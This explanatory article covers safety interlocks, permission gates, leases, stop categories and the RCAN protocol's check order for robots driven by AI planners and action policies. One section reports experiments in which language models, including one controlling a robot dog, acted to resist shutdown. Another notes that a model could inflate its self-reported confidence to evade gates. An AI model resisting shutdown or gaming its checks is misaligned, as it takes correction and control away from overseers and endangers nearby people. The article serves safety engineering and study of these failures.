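# Safety interlocks and override permissions for AI components in robot control

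## What is a safety interlock, and where does an AI component sit in a robot's control system?

A safety interlock is a device or piece of logic that prevents an operation until stated conditions hold. For example, a switch keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open, and factories fit similar switches to the gates of robot cages. An interlock may be mechanical (a bolt that blocks a movement), electrical (a relay that breaks a circuit) or software.

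Industrial robots have mostly repeated programs that engineers wrote in advance. A robot may now take its commands from an AI component, a learned or language-model part of its software that proposes plans, actions or stops. No one has specified in advance exactly what such a robot will try to do, so a safety controller has to determine which commands take effect. The safety controller is a part of the control system, separate from the AI component, that can block motion and whose decision is final.

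### From an instruction to the motors

A warehouse robot, for example, might have a wheeled base that carries an arm with a gripper. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) counts warehousing as an industrial environment in ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for robot applications. The standard's definition of an industrial robot includes arms on mobile platforms, but its scope excludes hazards from the platform's movement. The robot's hardware is conventional, with the four main components listed in the Technical Manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency: the arm, or manipulator; the controller; the teach pendant, a portable device a worker uses to program the robot; and the end-effector, the tool at the end of the arm.

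Suppose a worker types "take the blue tote to the packing bench". A planner, usually a language model or a model that reads both images and text, breaks this instruction into subtasks such as "drive to aisle four" and "grasp the blue tote". Each subtask goes to an action policy, a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's joint readings and a short text command into movements. Roboticists call the common type a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) describes a system in which a high-level policy chooses the subtask and a low-level policy determines how to execute it.

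*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) expresses the same division as two conditional distributions. The planner, $\pi_{VLM}(l \mid o, I)$, picks a short instruction $l$ given the observations $o$ and the user's task $I$. The action policy, $\pi_{VLA}(a \mid o, l)$, picks an action $a$ given $o$ and $l$. Because the action policy does not receive the user's own words, $I$, an action policy instructed to "grasp the knife" has no information, in this scheme, about what the knife is for.

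The policy often outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. A motion controller computes joint commands from the chunk, and the drives, which are power electronics, supply current to the motors.

These layers run at very different speeds. On the four-legged robot in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026), the language model produces an output about once a second, a planner below it runs at 10 Hz, the learned policy at 50 Hz and the joint controller at 200 Hz. The humanoid in *WB-WAM* (2026) predicts 32 steps of movement at a time and executes the first 20 at 20 Hz before it plans again from fresh camera images, so each prediction controls one second of motion. Below that, a tracking policy runs at 50 Hz and a separate loop sends low-level motor commands at about 500 Hz. The humanoid's hand commands skip the encoder that feeds the tracking policy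 and go out directly as joint commands, so a check built into the tracking policy alone would presumably miss them.

Some systems have fewer layers. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a low-cost arm through software that repeatedly prompts the model for the next motion toward the user's goal. The model serves as both planner and action policy.

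A safety layer can intervene at several levels of this path. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible layout. A monitoring layer computes risk signals from perception, planning and control information. A "decision gate" then screens plans and triggers replanning when it rejects one, while an "action gate" enforces physical limits on control commands. At a lower level, in the drives, a function called Safe Torque Off keeps torque-producing energy from reaching the motor. While it is active, the planner and the policy can keep producing commands, but the motor will generate no torque from them.

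### The guarded door and its software equivalent

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, describes the classic interlock in its rules for movable guards, such as the door of a robot cell. The interlock must prevent hazardous functions from starting until the door is closed, and must give a stop command whenever the door is no longer closed. Some machines take long enough to stop that a person could open the door and reach a part that is still moving. These machines also need guard locking, which prevents them from starting until the door is closed and locked, and keeps the door locked until the risk of injury has ceased. If a component of the guard is missing or fails, the machine must not start, or must stop if it is already running.

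A door switch tests only whether the door is closed, and the robot is permitted to run only while the door stays closed. The switch's signal contains no information about what the robot is doing or why.

A software interlock replaces the door with a condition that a computer can test. *ROSClaw* (2026) presents a framework that connects language-model agents to robots through ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Code intercepts each of the agent's commands and checks it against an allowlist of interfaces and against speed limits. If the command fails either check, the code blocks it, records the attempt and returns a structured rejection so that the agent can plan again. The allowlist is needed because a speed limit on one command channel does not restrict another channel that moves the same wheels. A separate emergency stop halts the robot regardless of what the agent does.

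*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) concerns a more basic condition, whether there is a valid instruction at all. Action policies can start moving without one. One remedy the paper discusses is an interlock on the command channel, which controls from outside the policy whether the policy may act. It works much like the door switch, preventing motion when there is no command. It is also about as narrow, since an instruction that arrives but can't be carried out in the scene in front of the robot would need some other check.

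### Proposing, permitting and executing

Controlling a robot involves proposing a command (producing it as an output), permitting it (deciding that it may take effect) and executing it (turning it into movement). People often conflate these three acts when they say an AI "controls" a robot. A permission gate is a check between the proposal and the motors. It can allow a command, change it (by capping the speed, for instance), defer it or reject it.

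*LEASH* (2026) puts a safety gate between planning and execution in a robot directed by a language-model planner. When the planner proposes an action, the gate computes a safety score between 0 and 1 from the user's instruction, the camera images and robot state, the interaction history and the proposed action. The robot executes the action only if the gate approves it; otherwise, the planner must choose a safer action or end the task. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) also checks each plan before execution, testing it against invariants, which are conditions that must stay true throughout the task.

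An action can become unsafe after it has been approved. The action gate in *LEASH* reviews a skill only before the skill starts, but releasing the object may have become unsafe by the time the gripper is due to open. The system therefore has another gate that reviews such an operation just before it happens. Permission is also separate from knowing that a command exists. An agent in *ROSClaw* can discover which functions a robot offers, but the framework does not treat this discovery as authorization to use them.

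Motion authority is the right to command movement, which only one party holds at a time. A lease is permission for a limited task or period, and the safety controller can withdraw it. In the warehouse, the action policy might hold a lease to move the arm inside aisle four until the tote is on the base. If a person enters the aisle, the safety controller can end the lease early, whatever the policy's next chunk contains.

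### Stop, reset, resume

Suppose the arm is reaching for the tote when a worker steps into its path. If a laser scanner detects the worker and the safety controller halts the arm, that is a protective stop, which the safety controller triggers when a safety condition no longer holds. If the worker hits the red button, that is an emergency stop, which a person triggers to avert danger. Bringing the robot to rest at the end of a shift is a normal stop.

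ISO covers emergency, protective and normal stops in separate clauses. According to the OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for industrial equipment, the 2011 edition of the companion standard, ISO 10218-1, requires a robot to have at least one protective stop function designed to connect to external protective devices. Door switches and laser scanners are such devices. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, part of the company's safety rules, requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

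Some stops end by themselves when their cause disappears, but a latched stop stays in force until someone clears it. Emergency stop buttons latch. Under the Machinery Regulation, the device must sustain the stop command after the operator releases the button, until someone deliberately disengages it. Disengaging it must not restart the machine "but only permit restarting". A reset, which clears a latched stop, is therefore separate from resuming, which starts the motion again, because a machine that starts moving when someone clears a fault can injure that person.

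An accident in OSHA's manual shows what can happen when reset and restart are a single step. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This restored the sensor's signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck him. Nothing had latched, so cleaning the reflector acted as both reset and restart.

### The three stop categories

A stop also has to bring the robot's moving parts to rest, and how it does so depends on the power supply. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 (EN 60204-1 in Europe) defines three categories of stop.

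| Stop category | Power to the motors | Type of stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed at once | Uncontrolled |
| 1 | Kept on until the machine has stopped, then removed | Controlled |
| 2 | Kept on during the stop and afterwards | Controlled |

The *Stop Categories* page of Universal Robots' manual and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* agree on these definitions. In another document, Schneider Electric explains that "uncontrolled" means stopping motion by removing electrical power. The drives then can't help slow the arm, so its motion depends on brakes, friction and gravity. In a category 1 stop, the drives decelerate the arm before losing power. A category 2 stop leaves the robot stationary with the power on.

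Drive makers use other names for the functions that produce these stops, and manufacturers do not always match those names to the same stop categories. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates Safe Torque Off with category 0 and a timed version of Safe Stop 1 with category 1, but Universal Robots describes its category 2 stops as either Safe Stop 1 or Safe Stop 2. Checking what happens to the power is therefore a better way to compare two manuals than relying on the names.

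According to JVL's motor manual *Mac050*, the standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, chosen based on a risk assessment. It must also override all other functions in all modes. The Machinery Regulation allows an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

A safe state is the condition the robot should reach when the safety controller withdraws permission. The robot may still be moving or powered in that state. If the warehouse robot's gripper needs power to hold a heavy tote, for example, cutting every circuit drops the tote. The regulation requires that a piece held by the machine must not fall, and it allows certain circuits to stay connected to their energy source in order to hold parts. It also provides for an emergency stop that triggers "certain safeguard movements" where these are necessary. In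 its safe state, the warehouse robot may therefore have its wheels braked, its arm still and its gripper closed under power.

### Normal operation and overrides

Most of a safety controller's work is routine. It grants a lease, rejects a command that is too fast, stops the arm when someone walks by, and permits the next movement once the conditions are met again. This is normal operation, however often the robot stops, because every safety function is active.

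An override is an action that suspends a safety function or replaces another party's command. A technician who disables a light curtain to watch the gripper up close is doing the first, while a supervisor who takes the joystick to steer the robot around a spill is replacing the AI component's command and leaving every safety function working. Muting also suspends a safety function, but as part of the system's design. OSHA defines it as deactivating a presence-sensing device during a portion of the robot's cycle. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses for muting and overriding. Manual modes, in which people work near a live robot, have their own conditions.

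Replacing a command raises the question of which source has authority over the robot's motion. OSHA's glossary defines "single point of control" as an arrangement in which only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that, on a machine with several control positions, using one shuts out the others. Stop controls and emergency stops are exempt, so an operator at another position can still stop the machine.

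### Planner, action policy and monitor

Kim and colleagues sort the large pretrained models in robots by function into perception, reasoning and action. A perception model identifies what is in the scene and doesn't propose movements, but if it misses a person, every later step that relies on it will miss that person too. Permissions mainly concern the planner, the action policy and the monitor.

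A planner is slow and usually outputs text or a call to a ready-made skill. Its mistakes are typically semantic. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot could put a soft toy on a hot stove without exceeding any speed or force limit. A planner needs permission to propose subtasks, but it can work without direct access to the motors.

An action policy must send commands toward the motors many times a second. These commands are numbers, which a reviewer of written plans never sees. If they are wrong, the robot may move too fast, too far or too hard, or move when nobody has asked it to. No person could approve each command separately, so permissions that limit speed, space and time suit this role.

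A monitor watches the other components and produces a verdict or a request to stop. It needs access to a lot of information but doesn't need to control the robot. Monitors differ in what they are allowed to do with their verdicts, even within one system. Of the three gates in *LEASH*, only the first, which screens the user's instruction, can end the task. The two later gates can block a single step, and the planner, which runs on a more capable model with a larger reasoning budget, then decides whether to end the task.

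One product can fill several of these roles. Grover used GPT-6 Astra in the control loop, where it output the arm's next motion, and then added a check before the first motion. In the check, the same model, given the same camera images, had to say whether it would carry out the instruction, and its answer could stop the task before the arm moved.

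## Which commands may the AI issue in normal operation, and how is each one checked?

Engineers can limit an AI component by listing the actions it may request, setting bounds on each action, tying each request to a role, granting it control for a limited time, and requiring a person's approval for certain actions. These limits catch different mistakes, so a robot usually needs several of them.

The simplest way to limit the AI's commands is a fixed list of skills. The warehouse robot's planner might be able to call only "drive to a named place", "grasp a named object", "release" and "report". It could not set a motor current, because no skill on the list accepts one. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits a planner in this way. The planner calls tools through a constrained registry and writes out a structured request, and a separate process checks that the request suits the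 robot before running it. When the request involves an action policy, the surrounding software also clamps the policy's outputs, reducing any value above a limit to that limit.

A skill list limits which actions the AI may command, but not their parameters. It may allow "drive to", for example, without ruling out a destination beyond the edge of a loading dock. Bounds restrict the parameters by setting a maximum speed, a maximum gripping force and a workspace that the robot may not leave. If a command exceeds the speed limit, the gate can clamp the speed to the maximum, since a slower movement is usually still useful. The gate should reject a destination beyond the dock, because clamping it to the nearest permitted point would send the robot to the dock's edge.

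RCAN (Robot Communication and Autonomy Network) is an open protocol for robots that AI models help to control. Its *Safety Conformance* page recommends a configuration that caps driving speed at 1.0 m/s and turning speed at 2.0 radians per second. A force limit needs hardware that can measure or estimate force, but the page's sample hardware declaration lists no force sensors.

With roles, permission depends on who sent the request, so a visitor can view the robot's status while an operator can drive it. Actions that engineers have named in advance, such as lifting a load above a certain weight, must wait for human approval. This lets a person judge each case, but it is the slowest of these limits.

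### A permission table for one robot

For the warehouse robot, a table of permissions could look like this:

| Action | May the AI component do it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensors | Yes | Valid identity; no lease needed |
| Navigate | Yes | Lease on the base; permitted aisles; speed cap; stopping-distance check |
| Grasp | Yes, for listed objects | Lease on the arm and gripper; force and weight limits; a person approves any unlisted object |
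| Stop | Yes, always | None |
| Reset | No | An operator clears the stop after checking the area |
| Change limits | No | An authorized engineer does it while the robot is stopped |

Reading a sensor does not move the robot, so it does not require a lease. This lets a monitor watch a robot that another program controls. On Spot, a four-legged robot, the services that only read images or the robot's state work without a lease, according to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*. The table still requires a valid identity because the cameras also film the people who work in the warehouse.

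Navigation is the easiest kind of movement to permit automatically, because software can check the route against a map and the speed against a measured distance. Grasping involves contact, and its safety depends on the object. RCAN's *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer* gives a sample configuration that requires human approval for all manipulation, but for navigation only where people are nearby. Approving every grasp would be impractical in a warehouse. At one tote a minute, an eight-hour shift would produce 480 requests, and whoever answered them would probably stop reading them. The table therefore requires approval only for grasping unlisted objects.

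The AI component may always stop the robot, because a mistaken stop usually wastes time, while refusing a stop can injure someone. RCAN's *§2 Role-Based Access Control* requires a robot to honor an emergency stop from any sender, regardless of role.

Resetting a stop is different because the AI component may have caused it, and its cameras may not cover the spot where a worker is standing. Under RCAN's safety rules, the robot stays stopped until an operator sends an authenticated command to clear the stop. However, *Safety Conformance* contradicts itself about who clears a stop triggered by an unresponsive AI component. In one sentence, the robot waits until the AI component reconnects and clears the stop itself, but the steps below that sentence require an operator to clear it. Requiring an operator fits both the table and RCAN's general rule that an AI component cannot alter the state of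 an emergency stop.

The last row protects the checks in the other rows, because a speed cap would not restrict an AI component that could raise it. The same RCAN rule prohibits AI-issued commands from changing safety limits or turning off proximity monitoring.

### Roles in RCAN

RCAN is a small project's specification, without the standing of an ISO or IEC standard. According to RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026), Craig Merry designs and maintains the specification and hopes to transfer its governance to an independent foundation. It is useful here because it publishes an explicit order of checks, which lets readers follow one command from sender to motor.

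The sender's role largely determines how a command is handled. RCAN has seven roles, and each includes the permissions of the roles below it.

| Role | Level | Requests per minute | Longest session | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUEST | 1 | 10 | 5 minutes | View status, read data, chat |
| OPERATOR | 2 | 100 | 2 hours | Operate the robot |
| CONTRIBUTOR | 2.5 | 200 | 4 hours | Donate idle computing time |
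| ADMIN | 3 | 1,000 | 8 hours | Configure the robot, manage users |
| M2M_PEER | 4 | No limit | No limit | Let one robot command another |
| CREATOR | 5 | No limit | No limit | Control all hardware and software |
| M2M_TRUSTED | 6 | No limit | 24 hours | Command a whole fleet |

None of these roles belongs to an AI component as such. RCAN's sample log entry records a language model's command under an operator's identity and lists the model's name in a separate field. A role check would therefore treat the model's command like the operator's own, so RCAN needs the additional rule against AI components altering limits or stops.

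When a robot delegates a subtask to another robot or software agent, the subtask can't carry more permissions than the original request. If the request has "chat" rights, for example, the subtask can have only those rights or fewer. In RCAN's reference list of actions, chat rights, despite their name, cover driving to a location but not grasping.

### The order of checks

Suppose the worker's instruction to take the blue tote to the packing bench reaches the robot as an RCAN command. RCAN's *§6 Safety Invariants* lists eight steps, in this order:

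1. The robot validates the sender's token, a signed digital pass that contains the sender's role. Without a valid token, the request fails.
2. It checks whether the role and the permissions in the token cover the command. Driving the motors requires at least the OPERATOR role.
3. It counts the sender's recent requests and drops any that exceed the role's limit.
4. It scans the instruction for prompt injection, which is text designed to make a language model follow someone else's orders. If the scan returns a "block" verdict, the model never receives the instruction.
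5. It compares the confidence value attached to the model's command with a threshold.
6. If the action is one that needs human approval, it holds the command and waits.
7. It records the command in a log.
8. It sends the command to the driver, the software that operates the motors.

The model has to run between steps 4 and 5, because the injection scan must come before it and the confidence value comes after it. The first four steps concern the request, and the next two concern the action the model proposes. Because logging comes before dispatch, a record exists even if the movement damages the robot. An "ok" logged then means only that the command passed the checks, since the robot hasn't moved yet. Emergency stop messages skip the rate-limiting queue, and the robot processes them before any other message.

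The rate limits make these checks better suited to a planner than to an action policy. An operator may send 100 requests per minute, which is plenty for a planner that produces one subtask every few seconds. An action policy that outputs movements at 20 Hz would need 1,200 requests per minute, more than even an ADMIN may send. An engineer could run the checks once per subtask or once per chunk of movements, but a lower layer would then need to limit the individual values within each chunk.

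The confidence check in step 5 is optional, and engineers can set a different threshold for each kind of action. RCAN's sample thresholds are 0.85 for navigation and 0.90 for manipulation. If a command's confidence value is below the threshold, RCAN's *§16 AI Accountability* allows the robot to block the command, pass it to a more capable model, or let it through and log that it bypassed the gate. A command with no confidence value fails the check. The model may supply this value itself, so a wrong command can pass if the model assigns it high confidence.

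The sample configuration also sets a confidence threshold of 0.50 for emergency stops, with a comment that emergency actions are "always considered". If an engineer combined that threshold with the "block" response, the robot could refuse a stop that the AI component requested with a confidence of 0.4. That would break the rule that a robot honors a stop from anyone, so an emergency stop should have no confidence threshold.

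### Waiting for a person

Engineers use the robot's configuration file to list the action types that need human approval. When a command matches one of them, the robot must hold it and notify the people responsible. The notice contains the command's identifier, the action type, a readable description and the time allowed for a reply. If an authorized person approves, the robot carries out the command and logs both messages. If that person refuses, the robot drops the command and returns an error.

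A sample file in version 1.2 of RCAN requires approval before the robot deploys its arm. The system sends a notice by WhatsApp and blocks the command if nobody answers within 30 seconds. But the specification also permits the setting "allow", under which the robot acts if nobody answers in time, for example because the person has left the room. RCAN's guidance for safety engineers, *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations*, rules this out and requires an operator's confirmation before the action proceeds.

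The documents also differ on who may approve. Section 16 still lets an OWNER (level 4) or a CREATOR approve. Version 2.1 removed the OWNER role and gave its permissions to ADMIN (level 3). Level 4 now belongs to M2M_PEER, which is another robot, so software that checked only for level 4 or above would accept that robot's message as a person's approval. The guidance for safety engineers requires only an authenticated OPERATOR.

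That guidance classifies the blocking of high-consequence actions as safety-relevant because a failure could let the robot move dangerously. It does not classify the role system as safety-relevant, because it treats a failure there as a security problem that does not directly cause dangerous movement. It also states that conforming to RCAN does not by itself make a system safety-rated.

There is little evidence about how well RCAN's checks work on real robots. In May 2026, the project still described its measurements of rejection rates and approval delays as in progress. RCAN's *§23 Safety Benchmark Protocol* defines tests that measure only speed. For example, at least 95% of emergency stop calls must produce a confirmed halt within 100 milliseconds. By default, the tests run the code on mock inputs with no robot connected. The specification includes some passing figures to illustrate the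 file format, but they are not published results.

The closest thing to a later result is a provisional case study that the companion project robot-md had online in June 2026. It covers one small arm controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. The tests included denying attempts to bypass the gate, rejecting replayed commands and moving six joints through their range 100 times. OpenCastor's *Driving a Real Robot from a Terminal* describes a demonstration with the same model of arm, in which the AI coding agent Claude Code is meant to drop a red LEGO brick into a bowl. These are signs that the software runs on hardware, but they don't measure how many harmful or harmless commands it blocks.

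### Who holds the lease on Spot

RCAN's token defines what a sender may do, but two operators with valid tokens could still send conflicting commands. Boston Dynamics avoids this on Spot by using leases to assign control of motion. Only one client (a program or a handheld tablet) can hold the lease on a given part of the robot at a time. A lease can cover the whole body or just the arm, gripper or legs.

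A client acquires the lease when no other client owns it. It keeps sending signals to retain the lease, attaches a version of the lease to every command, and returns the lease when finished. The robot rejects a command if its lease is older than the newest one the robot has on record.

Each lease has a number, and newer leases get higher numbers. Suppose a worker's tablet holds lease 5 and an AI program then takes control with lease 6. The program can delegate control to Spot's navigation service with a sub-lease, written [6, 1], and the navigation service can delegate to the service that executes movements with [6, 1, 1]. If the tablet now sends a command under lease 5, the robot rejects it because 5 is lower than 6. The robot also rejects a command that the tablet sent before the handover if it arrives afterward.

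A client can forcibly take a lease that another client is using. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a human "who is aware of what they're taking control from". However, DroneDeploy, whose software agent can control Spot, documents a function named "acquire" that forcibly takes the lease if another client holds it. If a script calls this function automatically, the takeover may happen without anyone checking what the robot was doing.

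When the signals from the owner stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another client may acquire it. If the owner reconnects before another client does, the lease becomes "fresh" again and the owner keeps control.

When a lease on Spot lapses, someone else can take control, but a separate mechanism determines whether the motors may have power. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, registered clients check in by answering a challenge that changes each time, which helps prove that the connection is live. A check-in can permit motor power, but it doesn't turn the motors on. If a client misses its deadline, the service no longer permits motor power. For the client whose connection the robot's firmware verifies, the deadline can be as long as 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours), so the protection depends heavily on the deadline chosen. Since software version 3.3, operators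 have also been able to run Spot without this service. An engineer who gives an AI program the lease therefore has to decide separately what a walking robot should do if that program crashes.

RCAN addresses this case with time limits too. Waiting for a two-hour operator session to expire would be far too slow to catch a crash, so the robot must also stop when it loses its network connection. One sentence of the specification requires the stop within one "latency budget", a period set for each robot, while another recommends waiting for two. A sample robot has a budget of 3 seconds. At 1.0 m/s, it could travel 3 meters before stopping under the first wording and 6 meters under the second, unless another check stopped it sooner.

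### The stopping-distance check

None of RCAN's eight steps checks where the robot is going, so a command from the holder of a valid lease can pass them all and still direct the robot into a shelf. RCAN leaves that check to the robot itself, and no remote command may bypass the robot's own checks. RCAN's recommended configuration triggers an emergency stop when an obstacle is within 0.3 meters.

A fixed distance works only below a certain speed, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review of how software can authorize a robot's actions at run time, gives a formula for the room a robot needs:

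$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $t$ is the delay between sensing an obstacle and starting to brake, $a$ is the braking deceleration and $m$ is a safety margin. During the delay, the robot travels $vt$ at full speed. Braking then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$.

Suppose the AI component asks the warehouse robot to drive at 1.5 m/s. The delay is 0.3 seconds, the brakes slow the robot at 1.5 m/s² and the margin is 0.2 meters. The robot travels 0.45 meters before it brakes and 0.75 meters while braking, so with the margin it needs 1.40 meters.

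The gate refuses the command if the sensors' measurement of 1.6 meters of clear floor could be wrong by 0.3 meters, because the robot can then rely on only 1.3 meters. A command for 1.2 m/s passes, because its three terms are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.20 meters, a total of 1.04 meters. Instead of refusing a command, a gate that can modify commands could cap the speed at about 1.42 m/s, the highest value that fits within 1.3 meters.

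A fixed trigger distance is less safe at higher speeds. With the same delay and brakes, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s stops in exactly 0.3 meters, with no margin. At RCAN's recommended maximum of 1.0 m/s, it would travel 0.3 meters before it started to brake.

The result also depends on conditions that the AI component may have no information about. If a wet floor reduced braking to 0.9 m/s², the robot would need 1.36 meters of clearance at 1.2 m/s, and the gate would have to reject the command. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. At 1.2 m/s with normal braking, the robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop, during which a person walking toward it at 1 m/s would cover 1.1 meters. The check would then have to require 2.14 meters of clearance.

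Or expresses the treatment of uncertainty as a general rule. Each constraint $c_k(a,s)$, where $a$ now stands for the proposed action and $s$ for the state of the world, is zero or negative when the action satisfies it. The gate considers every state in a set $U$ that the evidence leaves open, and authorizes the action only if

$$\max_{s \in U}\ \max_k\ c_k(a,s) \le 0$$

In the example, the true clearance could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 1.9 meters, so the gate tests the command against 1.3 meters. As the evidence gets worse, the set of possible states grows, so the gate permits less.

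This only works if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot's map is out of date or its view of a pallet is blocked. The planner proposes a shortcut, a check of the instruction finds nothing malicious, and the motion controller accepts the speed because it treats the old map as valid. No component checks whether the information about the world is good enough to act on. Every component keeps running and no error appears, which is why Or calls this a silent failure.

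That check is one of seven in Or's scheme. The others cover whether the action matches what people want, whether the robot can physically do it, whether site rules allow it, whether it will remain safe over the next few seconds, what the robot should do if the gate refuses, and whether someone could reconstruct the decision afterwards. Or, the chief executive of a company called STATE16, synthesized the scheme from existing research and doesn't test it on a robot in the review.

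It does suggest three useful ways to score a gate. The first is the share of invalid actions on which the gate intervenes, and the second is the share of valid actions it interrupts. The third counts only interventions that arrive before the robot is physically committed to the action, so a gate that always intervenes too late would score zero on it, even if it scored perfectly on the first measure.

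### Hazards of meaning

A command can pass every geometric check and still cause damage. Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear a table, and the planner issues a command to put a phone in a basin of water. The path is free of obstacles, the arm moves slowly, the gripper holds the phone gently, and the basin is inside the permitted workspace, but the water ruins the phone.

The checks fail here because nothing in their inputs represents the hazard. A stopping-distance check receives speeds and distances, and a workspace check receives coordinates, so neither can distinguish a phone from a plastic cup of similar size. More accurate sensors would not help, since the distances were already correct. Or makes the same point about control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system within a set of safe states. They can enforce physical limits that someone has written down,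 but they don't determine whether an action makes sense for the task.

An engineer could add a rule against placing electronics in liquid. The robot would have to recognize the phone as electronic and the basin as full, and the rule would fail if either label were wrong. The engineer would also have to anticipate other hazards, such as the soft toy on the hot stove. Gates like *LEASH* can cover hazards that nobody has listed, but they rely on a learned model's judgment.

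Human approval helps only if the request contains the information that matters. A person would probably approve "place object in container" but would refuse "place phone in basin of water". If the planner writes the request and has wrongly classified the basin as empty, the request will contain the same error.

Checks of meaning, by contrast, can miss physical hazards. "Move to the target pallet" is a reasonable instruction, but its wording doesn't show whether the robot is going too fast to stop. The two checks also belong at different points in the robot's software. The distance check has to run repeatedly, close to the motors, because clearance changes as the robot moves. The check of meaning has to run where the user's request, the object and the destination are all available, usually before the subtask reaches the action policy.

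## What makes the limits binding on the AI?

Engineers can tell a planning model in its prompt never to drive faster than 1 m/s, or they can have a separate controller cap the speed at 1 m/s. The prompt makes higher speeds less likely, but the model can still output 2 m/s, and the prompt can't then slow the robot. The controller reduces 2 m/s to 1 m/s however the model arrived at the number.

The effect of a shutdown instruction varies widely between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and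 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behavior in simulation but did not eliminate it. Researchers disagree about what such tests show. Thorstad argues that the results from tests with math problems are weak evidence about catastrophic situations, partly because a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down.

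A prompt is hard to rely on for enforcing a speed limit because its effect depends on the model and the wording, and a software update can change either. Prompts are still worth writing because they reduce the number of commands that a gate has to reject and can warn against hazards that depend on what the objects are, such as the phone in the basin.

### Four conditions for enforcement

A separate controller enforces a limit only if every command path passes through the controller, the AI component cannot change it, and the controller has its own sensor data and fails to a safe state.

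Some of the paths that carry commands to a robot's motors are easy to miss. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer that screens the actions of simulated robots, but the layer covers only one arm of a two-armed robot. Its test for forbidden zones also ignores height, so it can't detect the arm approaching a boundary by moving straight up or down. The safest way to find every path is to work backward from each motor, listing everything that can make it turn. The list may include a maintenance port, a handheld controller and a second program on the robot's network. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires the safety-related parts of a control system to apply coherently to a whole assembly of machines.

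The gate's settings need protection as well. If the gate reads its speed limit from a file on the computer that runs the AI component, a coding agent with permission to edit files there could raise the limit, perhaps by accident while fixing an unrelated fault. One remedy is to run the safety functions on separate hardware. NVIDIA says its robot computer IGX Thor contains a safety processor that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs. A weaker form of separation is to run the AI software and the safety-critical functions in different virtual machines on one computer.

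Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. This includes changes the machine generates while it is learning. The machine must also protect its safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, identify the safety software installed on it, and collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

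A gate also needs its own information about the world. If it relies on the planner's list of detected objects, it will miss any worker not on that list, whereas a laser scanner that reports directly to the safety controller could still detect the worker. The layer that Qin and colleagues tested has a less obvious form of this problem. Its "force limit" check multiplies the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compares the result with a limit in newtons. This makes it a second speed limit, since it doesn't measure contact force. An arm pressing hard on someone's hand could pass the check if its commanded movement was small.

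Finally, the gate itself can crash. If the robot halts only when the gate sends a "stop" message, it will keep moving after a crash. Engineers avoid this by making the drives depend on a continuous permission signal, which stops if the gate crashes or a cable is cut. The controller that brings the robot to a safe state then has to keep working without the gate.

### Confidence scores

Some gates, such as RCAN's optional confidence check, rely on a number that the AI component may report about itself. A self-reported number does not meet the requirement for independent data.

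A confidence score is calibrated if the commands with a score of $p$ turn out to be correct a fraction $p$ of the time:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not be a safety limit. At RCAN's sample threshold of 0.90 for manipulation, one in ten of the commands that barely pass would be wrong. A robot that made 60 such grasps an hour would get about six wrong. Some of these errors would only drop a tote, but the score does not measure how dangerous an error would be.

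Calibration can also fail in the cases the check is meant to catch. If a model mistakes a phone for a plastic cup, it may be highly confident about putting the "cup" in water, because the same error affects both the action and the confidence score. Training can make this worse if it rewards completed tasks and a low score blocks the task, because the model can then earn more reward by reporting higher scores.

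An engineer can measure calibration without access to the model's internals by comparing logged confidence scores with actual outcomes, although the result may not hold if the lighting or the model changes. Until someone has done this at the site, it is safer to use a score to add restrictions than to lift them. The system might slow the robot or send the command to a person when the score is low, but it should keep every other check in force however high the score is.

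### The Simplex architecture

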